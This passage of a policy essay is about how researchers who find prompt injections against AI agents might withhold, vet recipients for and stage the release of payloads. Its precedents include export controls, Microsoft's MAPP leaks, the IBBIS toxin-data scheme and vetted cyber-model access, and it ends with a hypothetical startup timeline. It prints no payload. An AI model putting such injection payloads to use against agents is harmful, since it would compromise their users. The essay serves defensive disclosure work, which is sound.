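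Not every restricted payload needs a licence. Most information isn't on the list of items that need one for most destinations, although sanctions and rules on military uses may still apply. But someone has to check what the material is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A university may have an office for this, while a startup will probably have to pay a lawyer. The cost isn't a good reason to publish a dangerous payload, but the release plan should account for it, and a researcher can reduce it by restricting fewer things.

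### The Wassenaar rules on intrusion software

The controls most likely to affect attack research come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which several dozen countries agree on a common list of sensitive exports and apply it through their own laws. In December 2013 they added entries on "intrusion software", which roughly means software that gets past a device's protections to take or change data or to run instructions from outside. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The entries covered the tools for generating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it, but not the software itself.

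The United States proposed its version on 20 May 2015, the day Logjam became public. Security researchers objected that defenders use the same tools and know-how as spyware companies. A researcher might have needed a licence to explain to a foreign manufacturer how an attack on its product worked, and a company might have needed one to discuss the flaw with its own engineers abroad. Attackers would have ignored the rule. The government withdrew the proposal and went back to negotiate.

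In December 2017 the member countries agreed that the controls on know-how would no longer cover vulnerability disclosure or the exchange of information needed to respond to an attack. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. The United States' own rules, which took effect in March 2022, include these exemptions and a broader exception that allows many other security exports without an individual licence, with tighter limits for governments that Washington considers a risk.

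The exemption suits the first tier of a release plan much better than the later ones. It covers telling a foreign developer how an attack works so that the developer can repair its model. It doesn't obviously cover sending the same material to a foreign university that wants to study attacks in general, because the university isn't responsible for the repair. For that, a researcher would have to rely on the broader exception or show that the material isn't controlled.

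It is also unclear how these terms apply to agents. A prompt injection in plain English may not count as software, so the rules may not cover most payloads. A generator that writes and delivers injections is closer to what the drafters meant to control, and the 2017 exemptions don't cover tools. A team that plans to share a generator across borders should get legal advice first.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

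Differential cryptanalysis met most of the five conditions for useful withholding. DES had a built-in defence against it, and rediscovery took more than a decade. The dangerous detail could be kept separate because IBM could publish the algorithm without the reasoning behind it, although outsiders later worked out several of the design rules from the published tables. The few people who knew the technique didn't leak it. But defenders outside IBM and the NSA didn't get what they needed. In the simple model, S was close to 1 and D was large, so the verdict on withholding depends on how much weight American intelligence gets relative to the users of other ciphers.

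The export controls did much worse. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves or learn it from published work, so there was little to keep secret. Meanwhile, most internet users went without the strong encryption they needed to defend themselves.

The comparison is weakest for encryption itself, which is chiefly a defensive tool. Encryption did hurt the NSA, which gathered intelligence by reading other people's messages. But publishing a working injection helps criminals, whereas publishing a good cipher doesn't give them a way to break into a bank. The failure of the export controls is therefore strong evidence against restricting filters, detectors and advice on safe settings, but only weak evidence against restricting payloads and generators.

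Inman's fears also turned out to be exaggerated. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments and companies had adopted the new encryption much more slowly than he expected, so the NSA lost less intelligence than he had feared. He said that today he would be more interested in how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available to protect businesses. His account is good evidence that officials can overestimate the harm from publication, but attackers may be much quicker to copy a working injection than governments were to replace their code machines.

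The NSA was also an awkward choice of reviewer, because an agency that breaks codes can benefit when a weakness stays unfixed. Before agent researchers give a government institute their full set of attacks, they should get a written answer on whether it may pass them to intelligence agencies.

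## Have vetted recipients kept what they were given?

A government institute, university or security company that receives a set of attacks may promise not to pass them on. The best evidence of how well recipients keep such promises comes from Microsoft, which gives security companies early details of flaws in its products. One of those companies broke its agreement in 2012, and people have since suspected that leaks led to two waves of mass attacks. Newer schemes for sharing dangerous biological data and powerful AI models check some applicants more closely but are too new to have much of a record.

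### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft releases most of its patches on one Tuesday a month, and attackers study them to work out which flaws they fix. Security companies can protect customers who haven't installed a patch yet, but only if they know what to look for. Microsoft therefore gives members of the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) technical details in advance, and sometimes proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates the flaw and which an attacker could adapt.

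Microsoft requires members to sign a nondisclosure agreement and to show beforehand that they can protect its data. They must sell products that block attacks on Microsoft's customers, and they may not make tools for breaking into systems, even for legitimate testing. They report on how they used the information 10 and 30 days after each release, and Microsoft can suspend or expel members that do too little. These reports show whether a member protected its customers, but not whether it passed the details to someone else.

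The first known breach came in 2012, when Hangzhou DPTech Technologies leaked a major Windows exploit, according to Windows Central (2025). Microsoft suspended a Chinese member that year for violating its agreement, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute that favours excluding Chinese companies from such programmes. In 2021, hackers used flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server, to compromise tens of thousands of organisations. Microsoft reportedly suspected that Chinese members had misused MAPP information in that case too.

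### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

The most recent suspicion concerns attacks on SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. The attacks affected only organisations that ran it on their own servers.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Contestants at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, demonstrate an attack that combines two SharePoint flaws |
| 24 June to 7 July | Microsoft sends MAPP members three notices about the flaws |
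| 7 July | Attackers make the earliest known attempts to exploit them |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases patches, which turn out to be incomplete |
| 18 July | One group starts using the flaws to install ransomware |
| 19 to 21 July | Microsoft confirms the attacks and releases fuller patches |
| 25 July | News breaks that Microsoft is investigating a possible MAPP leak |
| 20 August | Microsoft's new limits on some members become public |

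Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) gives the competition date, and FDD gives the dates of the notices. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) suggests that attacks began as early as 7 July. It names three groups based in China and says two of them work for the state. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) acknowledges that the July update only "partially addressed" the flaws. Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025) reports that attackers took over more than 400 servers.

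The attackers of 7 July can't have learned about the flaws from the patch, because Microsoft released it the next day. Dustin Childs, of the security company Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, concluded that "a leak happened here somewhere". SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* reports that he thought the details came from MAPP, whose first notice goes out two weeks before the patch. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) cites unnamed people who said Microsoft was investigating the same possibility.

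The timing fits a MAPP leak, but it also fits other explanations. The attackers could have found the flaws independently, or the details could have leaked from the contestants or organisers, who had known them since May. Childs's organisation runs the competition, so he is well informed but not a detached observer. And because MAPP members learn of flaws shortly before each patch, any attack in the last days before a patch will look as if it came from a MAPP leak.

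A leak from MAPP is therefore a reasonable suspicion, but the public evidence doesn't establish one. Microsoft had told members about the flaws, about a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme, and Chinese groups were probably attacking SharePoint before the patch came out. No published evidence connects a particular member to the attackers, and the outcome of Microsoft's investigation doesn't appear to be public. The Chinese government denied involvement in the attacks.

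Microsoft's spokesman said only that the company knew MAPP could be abused and that it removed members who broke their contracts. FDD writes that Microsoft's new limits appear to confirm that Beijing passes MAPP information to hackers, and Windows Central infers that Microsoft found leaks, but suspicion alone would be reason enough for a company to limit access.

Microsoft put out roughly 160 monthly releases from 2012 to July 2025, so one known breach and two suspected leaks would make about one incident for every 50 releases. The true rate could be higher, because nobody would notice a leak that an intelligence service used quietly, or lower, because the two suspicions may be wrong. Even a low rate can do serious harm. A leak in most months might do little damage, but the two suspected ones involved flaws that attackers used against hundreds or thousands of organisations.

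### When the law overrides a promise

Microsoft had relied on contracts, which work if members are honest or afraid of expulsion. Since the SharePoint attacks, it also considers whether a member's government can force the member to hand over what it knows.

FDD describes several ways information could reach the Chinese state. A 2017 law requires companies to assist national intelligence work. Another rule requires researchers and software companies to report vulnerabilities they discover to the industry ministry first. Many companies also reportedly submit vulnerabilities to a Ministry of State Security database in return for financial benefits. The reporting rule may not cover MAPP notices, because a company arguably hasn't discovered a flaw that Microsoft described to it. The intelligence law is broader, and a company that received a demand under it would have little reason to refuse because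 of its contract with Microsoft.

A recipient can therefore sign a nondisclosure agreement sincerely and still be unable to keep it. Checks on the recipient's character or past conduct won't reveal the problem, because a law-abiding company may be more likely to comply with an official demand. The threat of expulsion won't prevent it either, since defying the state could harm the company far more than losing access. An intelligence law of this kind also affects every member in the country. A dozen companies under one such law are closer to a single recipient that may leak on request than to a dozen recipients whose leaks are independent, as in the simple model of withholding.

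Applicants to MAPP now have to disclose any duty to report vulnerabilities to third parties. Companies in countries with such duties stay in the lowest of four tiers:

| Tier | Notice before the patch | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies with a legal duty to report vulnerabilities, which get general information but no proof-of-concept code |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies with no such duty |
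| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data and protect customers effectively |
| Validate | By arrangement | Invited members that help Microsoft test its guidance |

Microsoft says in its summary that all new members start in the Entry tier, but in its longer explanation that those without reporting duties start in Entry+.

The new tiers reduce the damage from a leak more than they reduce its probability. In 2025, a leak of the first notice could have given attackers two weeks before the patch. A leak from the Entry tier now gives them six hours and no working code. The other tiers also limit attackers' head start, since the longest published notice period is five days. Honest companies in the lowest tier and their customers are worse off, because six hours leaves little time to build a defence.

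Microsoft's approach would protect agent research less well, because a recipient who gets the explanation of an injection but not the payload can often write a new payload. If a recipient's government could demand the material, the researcher should decide whether to give that recipient even the explanation.

China is an obvious example, but other countries have the same problem. Courts in many countries can order a university or company to produce documents, and a government institute may have duties to other agencies. A general promise of confidentiality doesn't specify who could lawfully override it.

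### The redesigned toxins

Biologists now have a scheme like the one the US advisory board wanted for the bird flu papers in 2012. It began with a discovery at Microsoft in late 2023. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a known toxin or virus. In tests run only on computers, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann found that AI tools could redesign the toxin ricin so that the software no longer recognised it. The study later expanded to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses.

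According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team decided that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well be told. Jacob Beal, who worked on the repair, saw no point in excluding people who could already do the work. The rule is good for limiting the harm from telling someone, because such people learn little that they couldn't find out alone. But it doesn't screen for bad intentions, and a capable person may never have thought of trying the experiment.

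For about ten months, the team worked in confidence with DNA companies, makers of screening software and officials. They told the wider industry around July 2024, once updated software was ready. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies, said the group had kept the work secret until it knew how to respond. His account is encouraging, though he was a member of the group and a leak that nobody used would be hard to detect. Conditions for secrecy were also unusually good, because the members knew each other, all wanted a fix, and needed to keep the secret for only months.

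Publishing the study was harder. Some experts wanted the team to share everything, while others thought it should share almost nothing. The team submitted a version to *Science* without the most sensitive details, and the journal's reviewers asked for some of them. In a podcast by Microsoft, Tessa Alexanian describes how the authors then judged each part by how much easier it would make things for someone who could already use the same open-source tools. That comparison let them restore a lot of information that their December 2024 preprint had left out. When the paper appeared in October 2025, they were still withholding material in three groups:

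- The redesigned protein sequences, which might save someone the work of setting up the tools.
- The same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software had caught, which would help more.
- Code from the project.

These groups correspond closely to parts of a finding about AI agents. The sequences are like payloads, the record of which ones passed the screen is like a dataset of successful attacks, and the code is most like a generator. Test results like those in the second group can make material more dangerous, so a researcher might reasonably give a recipient a thousand untested injections but withhold the list of the twenty that work.

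Anyone who wants the material applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* sets out the procedure:

1. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
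3. Approved applicants sign an agreement suited to the material they will receive, including nondisclosure terms.

The scheme also lets IBBIS release material once the risk subsides, and provides for trusted organisations to take over if IBBIS can no longer run it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. This addresses a problem many release plans ignore, that an author who handles requests by email may change jobs or lose interest while the data are still dangerous. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse such a scheme.

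Less is known about how the scheme works in practice. It was still in use in July 2026, when Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues again withheld their supplementary data and directed readers to IBBIS in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). Microsoft's description gives no number of requests, approvals or refusals, so an outsider can't tell whether the committee approves almost everyone, refuses almost everyone or has had hardly any applicants. Even yearly totals would help, without revealing anything dangerous.

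IBBIS is also not fully independent of the research. Alexanian, who works there, co-wrote both papers, and its funding for the scheme came from another author's employer. A critic who wants the data to check the results therefore has to ask an organisation that helped produce them. The expert committee may decide fairly, but critics would have more reason to trust it if it published its reasons for refusals or let applicants appeal.

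It isn't clear when IBBIS should release the material either. The 2026 paper found that two of four screening tools could reliably detect redesigned sequences even in very short pieces, and that newer versions of the other two had improved. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current AI tools may not be able to design proteins that still work and also evade updated screening. Both results make the withheld data look less dangerous than the team first feared. But Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as AI design tools improve, so the risk may not fall steadily. Old injections, by contrast, usually become less useful as developers replace their models, so it is easier to set a release date for them.

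### Who can use the strongest cyber models

AI developers have had to vet far more people for fuller access to the models that are best at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI started with different ideas about who should get this access.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) started in April by giving partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic wasn't releasing to the public. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed its checks to its Trusted Access for Cyber program. In June, Anthropic admitted another 150 organisations, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic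 expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)).

On 6 October, Anthropic brought Glasswing into an expanded version of its Cyber Verification Program, to which individuals and many more organisations can apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What applicants must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
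| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, and a description of their security work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them | Also evidence of that work, such as an accreditation, and background checks on staff | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Also authority to test those systems, and work that the tier below blocks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

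Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For the higher tiers, Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It also requires separate approval for work done for clients rather than on an organisation's own systems. This helps check purpose, because a trustworthy security company may still pass powerful tools to customers nobody has vetted.

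OpenAI's program is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals go through a government ID check and bank-style "know your customer" checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says the company may ask about an organisation's security abilities and planned defensive work. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, risk and intended use, and also how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion is a sensible way to allocate limited access, but it probably favours well-known organisations over a small company with a good reason to apply.

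Both companies also check how applicants protect their accounts, because an attacker who steals a vetted person's login can skip the vetting. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, and those who don't use one go back to ordinary access. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and, from 15 December, will require a phishing-resistant version in every tier. But organisations applying to Anthropic only have to attest to their security controls, so a careless one could overstate them.

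An identity check makes it harder to apply under a false name and easier to hold someone responsible afterwards. It wouldn't have stopped the 2012 MAPP breach, since Hangzhou DPTech was a real company with a security business. Certificates and published research show relevant skills, but an attacker may have them too. A past client's reference or a redacted report of earlier work is probably better evidence, because it shows that someone has trusted the applicant with sensitive access, but it doesn't show what the applicant would do if a government asked for the material. Anthropic's published checklist has no question like Microsoft's about duties to report vulnerabilities. The question matters here because a member in a country with such a duty might have to tell its government about flaws it used the model to find.

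The first version of Glasswing left out most small companies and independent researchers, though Anthropic had a separate route for open-source maintainers. Individuals can now get Defense Access, but they can't apply for either of the higher tiers, however experienced they are. A small testing company can qualify for Red Team Access without an accreditation, but only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. A startup in its first year therefore needs other proof, such as a recent CVE credit in its own name.

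Early members also kept an advantage. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, while it tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify. A water company that joined in June could therefore have more access than a similar one that applied in November, because of when it joined rather than anything the checks found about it. Anthropic may have good reasons for not taking access away from organisations that already depend on it.

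## How can a small startup vet recipients credibly?

Microsoft and Anthropic can pay people to check applicants. A ten-person startup that discovers an injection has no investigators and can afford only a few hours of a lawyer's time. If it also sells a product that blocks the attack, it profits when people believe that the attack is dangerous and that few others understand it.

The startup has to judge recipients well and give outsiders a reason to believe that it does. It can do one without the other. If a founder with excellent instincts decides alone and explains nothing, outsiders can't tell good judgment from favouritism towards customers. A firm can also publish its criteria, apply them faithfully and still send the payload to a criminal who meets them.

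### What the checks catch

Organisations that lend out confidential data have worked for decades on how to judge requests for it. Britain's Office for National Statistics developed the Five Safes framework for researchers who want to use its records. The five criteria are whether the project is appropriate, whether the researchers are trustworthy, whether the setting prevents misuse, how much harm the data could do, and whether the results reveal anything confidential. Only one of these is about the applicant's character. A startup that can't investigate applicants thoroughly can compensate by giving them less dangerous material or by keeping the material on its own machines.

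The quickest check is to verify the recipient's identity, which takes a few minutes with a photo ID and a video call. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA using an invented company name, a mobile number and a free email address, and the supplier sent it to a home in London. An identity check would probably have stopped that order, but not the 2012 leak from Microsoft's programme, because the recipient was a real company.

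Affiliation is only slightly harder to check, but an institutional email address proves little, since students and former staff often have one. Genomic databases require a stronger commitment. For example, researchers who want controlled data from dbGaP, the US government's archive of genetic studies, need an official at their institution to sign the application, which makes the institution answerable for them. A startup can ask for the same signature with almost no work or expense.

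A startup that trusts only famous laboratories shuts out independent researchers. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that African researchers often contributed data, language expertise and test tasks while institutions elsewhere kept control of the infrastructure. Vetting recipients by fame would add to that imbalance.

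Public registers may eventually help startups vet lesser-known organisations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that California passed a law in September 2026 under which organisations can earn a state designation as AI verifiers by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five organisations. A designation would show that an applicant is a serious evaluator, but not that it can keep a payload secret.

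Checking references takes an hour or two. Applicants name people who like them, so calling a former client or co-author they didn't name is more useful. The check identifies applicants nobody in the field has worked with, though some of those are just new. It won't catch a respected person who has decided to sell what they receive.

A genomic data access committee can compare an applicant's proposed study with the uses that the patients agreed to. A startup has nothing to compare an application with unless it writes down the permitted uses beforehand. It can then ask which system the applicant wants to test and why the published explanation isn't enough. A vague answer is a good reason to refuse, but a convincing one is weaker evidence than it used to be because a language model can write a plausible research proposal in seconds.

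Checking security practice takes longer, perhaps half a day. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) has the most useful list of questions. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts. It covers AI companies that let outside evaluators examine their closed models, so it applies to a startup's payloads only by analogy. Google supported the project, although the paper doesn't necessarily represent Google's views. Google would also be one of the companies granting access, so it has an interest in how such a framework describes the risks.

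For an evaluator who receives test data and results, Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as a high risk and deliberate use for harm as a low one. They call these ratings indicative, but the leak of Meta's LLaMA model is a good precedent. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved researchers without restricting what happened to the files, and the whole model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Approving the researchers did not control the copies, so a startup should ask where the file will be stored, who can open it and when the recipient will delete it. An applicant can lie on a questionnaire, but will find it harder to bluff if they have to show the storage folder on a video call.

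The startup can leave jurisdiction and ownership until last because checking them may require a lawyer. A company's registration is easy to look up, but finding out who controls its parent company may be harder. The startup can ask the applicant in writing whether any law or contract could oblige it to pass the material on, a question Microsoft added after the SharePoint attacks. It should also check export rules at this stage. Even a thorough check goes out of date if someone later buys the recipient, so the agreement should require the recipient to report a sale and delete the material before the sale closes.

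Even if a startup vets applicants well, an attacker it refuses could apply to another research team with similar material. Teams check applicants separately, so neither would know about the other application. MIT researchers found a similar weakness in a test they reported in 2024, in which 36 of 38 companies shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus.

The value of vetting also depends on how many people the startup admits. Suppose that 2% of applicants are attackers, and that the checks turn away 10% of honest applicants. These numbers are invented, but they allow a comparison of the chance that at least one recipient is an attacker:

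| Checks | 10 recipients | 40 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 55% |
| Catch 80% of attackers | 4% | 17% |
| Catch 90% of attackers | 2% | 9% |

Cutting the list from 40 recipients to 10 reduces the risk more than improving the checks enough to halve the number of attackers who pass them. It is also the only improvement that costs a small firm nothing, although the 30 organisations left out may have needed the material.

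### Ways to need less trust

A startup can host the material and let recipients use it there without giving them a copy. Hurel and colleagues recommend session logs, passwords that expire automatically and environments that block exports. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds supervised reading rooms and accounts limited to what each person's role requires. Hosting works well for a dataset or a generator, because nobody can memorise ten thousand attacks, but it works badly for a single payload, which may be three sentences long and easy to remember or photograph from the screen.

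Hosting also needs skills that a startup may not have. Charnock and colleagues warn that even leading AI companies may lack staff with the experience or time to run such safeguards. Secure enclaves, which let someone run a computation on data they can't see, require all parties to be online at once and may be too inefficient for large jobs. In the RUSI framework, the developer is solely responsible for the technical controls and shares most of the others with the evaluator. A startup guarding a payload is in the developer's position, so it would have to provide the expensive technical controls itself.

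If recipients must have copies, the startup can mark each one. A text with six places where either of two phrases would work has 2⁶ = 64 possible versions, enough to give each of 40 recipients a different one and trace a leaked copy to its recipient. But a short payload may not have six such places, and anyone who rewords it destroys the mark. Two recipients who compare their copies can also see where they differ. For a dataset, it is sturdier to include a few attacks that differ from copy to copy, although someone could publish only a part that contains none of them. A mark also shows whose copy leaked but not who leaked it, since an honest recipient may have had a break-in. Marking is most useful for deterring people who expect to be caught.

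The startup can also run the attacks itself against the defender's system and return only the results, as Gray Swan does with its full benchmark. NIST (2026), America's standards institute, began the initial phase of a similar programme this summer. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data it keeps in a sealed environment. According to NIST's *FAQs*, this is meant to keep test questions out of a model's training data. Keeping attacks away from criminals is harder, because an agent has to read an injection before it can resist it, and a defender that runs the agent on its own servers can record everything the agent reads.

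The startup would therefore have to run the agent itself, which means asking the defender for the agent's configuration and perhaps its software. A customer may agree, but a company that sells a rival filter probably won't, and a neutral laboratory would have to do the test instead. If the agent calls a model over the internet, the company that provides the model will also see the attack. That matters less if the startup has already reported the payload to that company.

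Even summary results can reveal withheld details. In 2008 geneticists showed that the summary statistics of a DNA study could reveal whether a particular person had taken part, and the US National Institutes of Health put such statistics under controlled access. Similarly, an attacker who could submit a series of slightly altered agents would learn from their scores which defences the attack gets around. Limiting each applicant to a few tests and rounding the reported success rates would reduce this risk.

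Defenders who receive only a score can't check the scoring for mistakes or try a variation. In Adan and colleagues' cases, researchers who designed their own evaluations but depended on other people's infrastructure had at most partial independence.

Finally, a startup can prove that it had a payload on a certain date without showing it to anyone. It uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can turn back. The firm combines the payload m with a long random string r and publishes the code:

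c = H(m, r)

When the startup later reveals the payload m and the random string r, anyone can recalculate the code c and check that it matches the one published earlier. Without the random string, someone could guess the wording of a short payload and check the guess against the code. This method, called a cryptographic commitment, removes one commercial reason for publishing early, since the startup can claim credit later. It doesn't prove that the payload works or that nobody else found it first, and a firm could commit to twenty guesses and reveal only the correct one. To convince people that an attack they can't see works, the startup has to let somebody they trust run it.

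### Giving outsiders a reason to believe it

Suppose the startup sells a filter for agents. It can give customers the payload early, refuse competitors, and turn down a critic who wants to check whether the attack is as bad as the press release suggested. It can describe each decision as caution, and may sincerely believe that it is.

The obvious first step is for the startup to declare its conflict of interest, so that readers can judge whether it matters. Zendel and colleagues do this well in *Voluntary Servitude*. They disclose that one author leads AI security research at Zenity, which sells a security platform for agents, and that another has worked there. They add that Zenity neither funded nor directed the research.

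A startup can also borrow from AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI systems. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the standard was published on 4 December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the system, have enough computing power and time, and control their methods and how they present their results. The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must also publish and follow a disclosure policy, which is why Transluce has one.

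AEF-1 was not designed for deciding who may receive a payload, and its conflict-of-interest checks have gaps even for its intended purpose. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that its question about staff covers only those who *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor, so an evaluator who left last month or is discussing a job can truthfully answer no. He says that when METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assessed Anthropic, one member of the team was in talks with Anthropic about a job. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.

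Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic, and these examples show gaps in a checklist but don't show that anyone changed a finding. Still, the remedies he cites are inexpensive and suit a startup well. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. American heart associations let experts with ties to an affected company or its competitor join a discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations. A startup could ask everyone who handles applications about jobs, consulting and offers over the past four years, and apply the same rule to its head of sales.

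Some conflicts of interest are too large to resolve by disclosing them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, holds that evaluators working inside AI companies should have no other significant business with them and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. A startup that sells its filter to a vendor it is reporting on would fail the first condition. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) classes research under contract to a provider as second-party and reserves "third-party" for research with no such contract. The startup needn't drop the customer, but it shouldn't present itself as independent of that vendor, and somebody else should decide what the vendor's competitors receive.

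A few procedures would make the remaining decisions easier to trust:

- **Criteria.** The startup publishes what it asks, what would get an applicant refused and which uses it permits. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from Canada's innovation department, takes the same line on evaluations, which is to document the methods openly and withhold only details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.
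- **Deadlines.** Applicants get an answer within, say, ten working days. Otherwise a firm can refuse a competitor by never replying.
- **Appeals.** Refused applicants get a reason and can appeal to an outside reviewer who had no part in the first decision. The reviewer earns a fixed fee, whatever the outcome.
- **Counts.** The startup reports how many applications it approved and refused, with separate figures for customers, competitors and everyone else.
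- **Equal timing.** Everyone approved for a tier gets the material on the same day.

The separate counts are probably the most valuable item because they would reveal favouritism, but they are easy to misread. If three competitors apply and the startup refuses two, the cause may be bias or two bad applications, so the outside reviewer should see the files and confirm the totals. A fair process can still misjudge people and let an attacker in, so it has to be combined with a short list of recipients and, where possible, no copies.

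A startup can avoid much of the conflict of interest by letting an outside body decide who receives its findings. CERT/CC can contact vendors and FLARE-AI can deliver a report to many of them, but neither has a standing committee to review requests from researchers who want a payload. A host like IBBIS, which handles requests for the redesigned toxins, is closer to what a startup needs. Kalkar and colleagues argue for a similar separation among AI verifiers, in which one body decides who qualifies and a funding system prevents a company from directly paying its evaluators. No small firm could endow a permanent host as Microsoft did, but several could share one.

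If an outside host vetted recipients, the startup would lose control over timing, and a host without expertise in agents might judge applications worse than the startup would. Using a host might still be worthwhile because startups often close or get bought, and the buyer may be a vendor whose flaw is described in the withheld material. Any release plan by a startup should name an organisation that will take over the material before the startup is sold.

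### An invented example

A hypothetical twelve-person firm sells a filter for AI agents. In January 2027 it finds an injection that works on agents from five vendors, one of which offers its model for download. One vendor is a customer. The recipients, dates and hours below are also hypothetical.

| Date in 2027 | What the firm does | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 11 January | Writes the release plan, engages an outside reviewer and a university laboratory, and publishes a commitment to the payload | 35 |
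| 12 January | Sends all five vendors the explanation, the payload that works on their own agent and a set of protective settings | 20 |
| 19 January | Announces which products are affected and when it will publish, and invites applications for testing | 8 |
| 26 January to 12 February | Checks nine applicants | 36 |
| 15 February to 5 March | Arranges tests for six of them | 48 |
| 9 March | Publishes the weakness, the measurements and the defence | 40 |
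| 7 September | Decides whether to release the payload, and publishes its counts | 12 |

The eight-week embargo is just inside Transluce's 60-day limit. One engineer handles all the vendors so that nobody receives contradictory answers, as Charnock and colleagues suggest companies do with evaluators. Three vendors reply within a week, and the firm asks CERT/CC to follow up with the other two. The firm also notifies two platforms that host the downloadable model, because the model's developer can't update copies that other people are running. Transluce's policy allows for this step.

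Two engineers with no sales role decide on the applications. The chief executive, who negotiated the contract with the vendor that is a customer, can comment but not vote. Nobody in this tier will receive the payload, so the checks can be fairly light and take about four hours each. The applicants are four companies that run agents, two rival filter makers, a university team, a freelance consultant and a company registered in December.

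The engineers approve both rivals and three of the four companies that run agents. The fourth withdraws when they ask which system it wants to test. They refuse the new company because they can't establish who owns it. They refuse the university team because its application describes a plan to collect payloads, which the test wouldn't provide. They also refuse the consultant, who has no institution to sign for him. He appeals with a redacted report of earlier work and the client's name. The reviewer calls the client and overturns the decision.

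The firm tests four of the six systems on its own machines. Neither rival will hand its filter to a competitor, so the university laboratory tests those two. The laboratory received the payload in January under the same agreement that makes it the backup host. One rival's filter blocks the attack more often than the firm's own. The plan requires the firm to include that result in its March paper, with the rival's permission, because the firm would otherwise have an obvious reason to leave the comparison out.

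By 9 March, four vendors have made the attack much less likely to succeed. The fifth, which makes the downloadable model, asks for another month. The firm still publishes on the agreed date but withholds the payload. It first recommends free changes to an agent's permissions, then mentions its own filter alongside its rivals'. If the payload had leaked in February, the plan would have required the firm to publish the protective settings that day.

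In September the laboratory finds that the payload still works on old copies of the downloadable model, so the firm doesn't release the payload. The firm reports that it received nine applications, of which it approved six and refused two, and one was withdrawn. It schedules another review for March 2028.

The whole process takes 199 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time, and only 36 of those hours go to checking applicants. Even if the firm had spent twice as long investigating each applicant, vetting would have taken less time than notifying vendors, running tests and writing the paper. The greater burden for a firm this size is probably keeping an engineer available for eight months, including weeks when a paying customer wants the same person.

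## Does restricted sharing delay defensive work?

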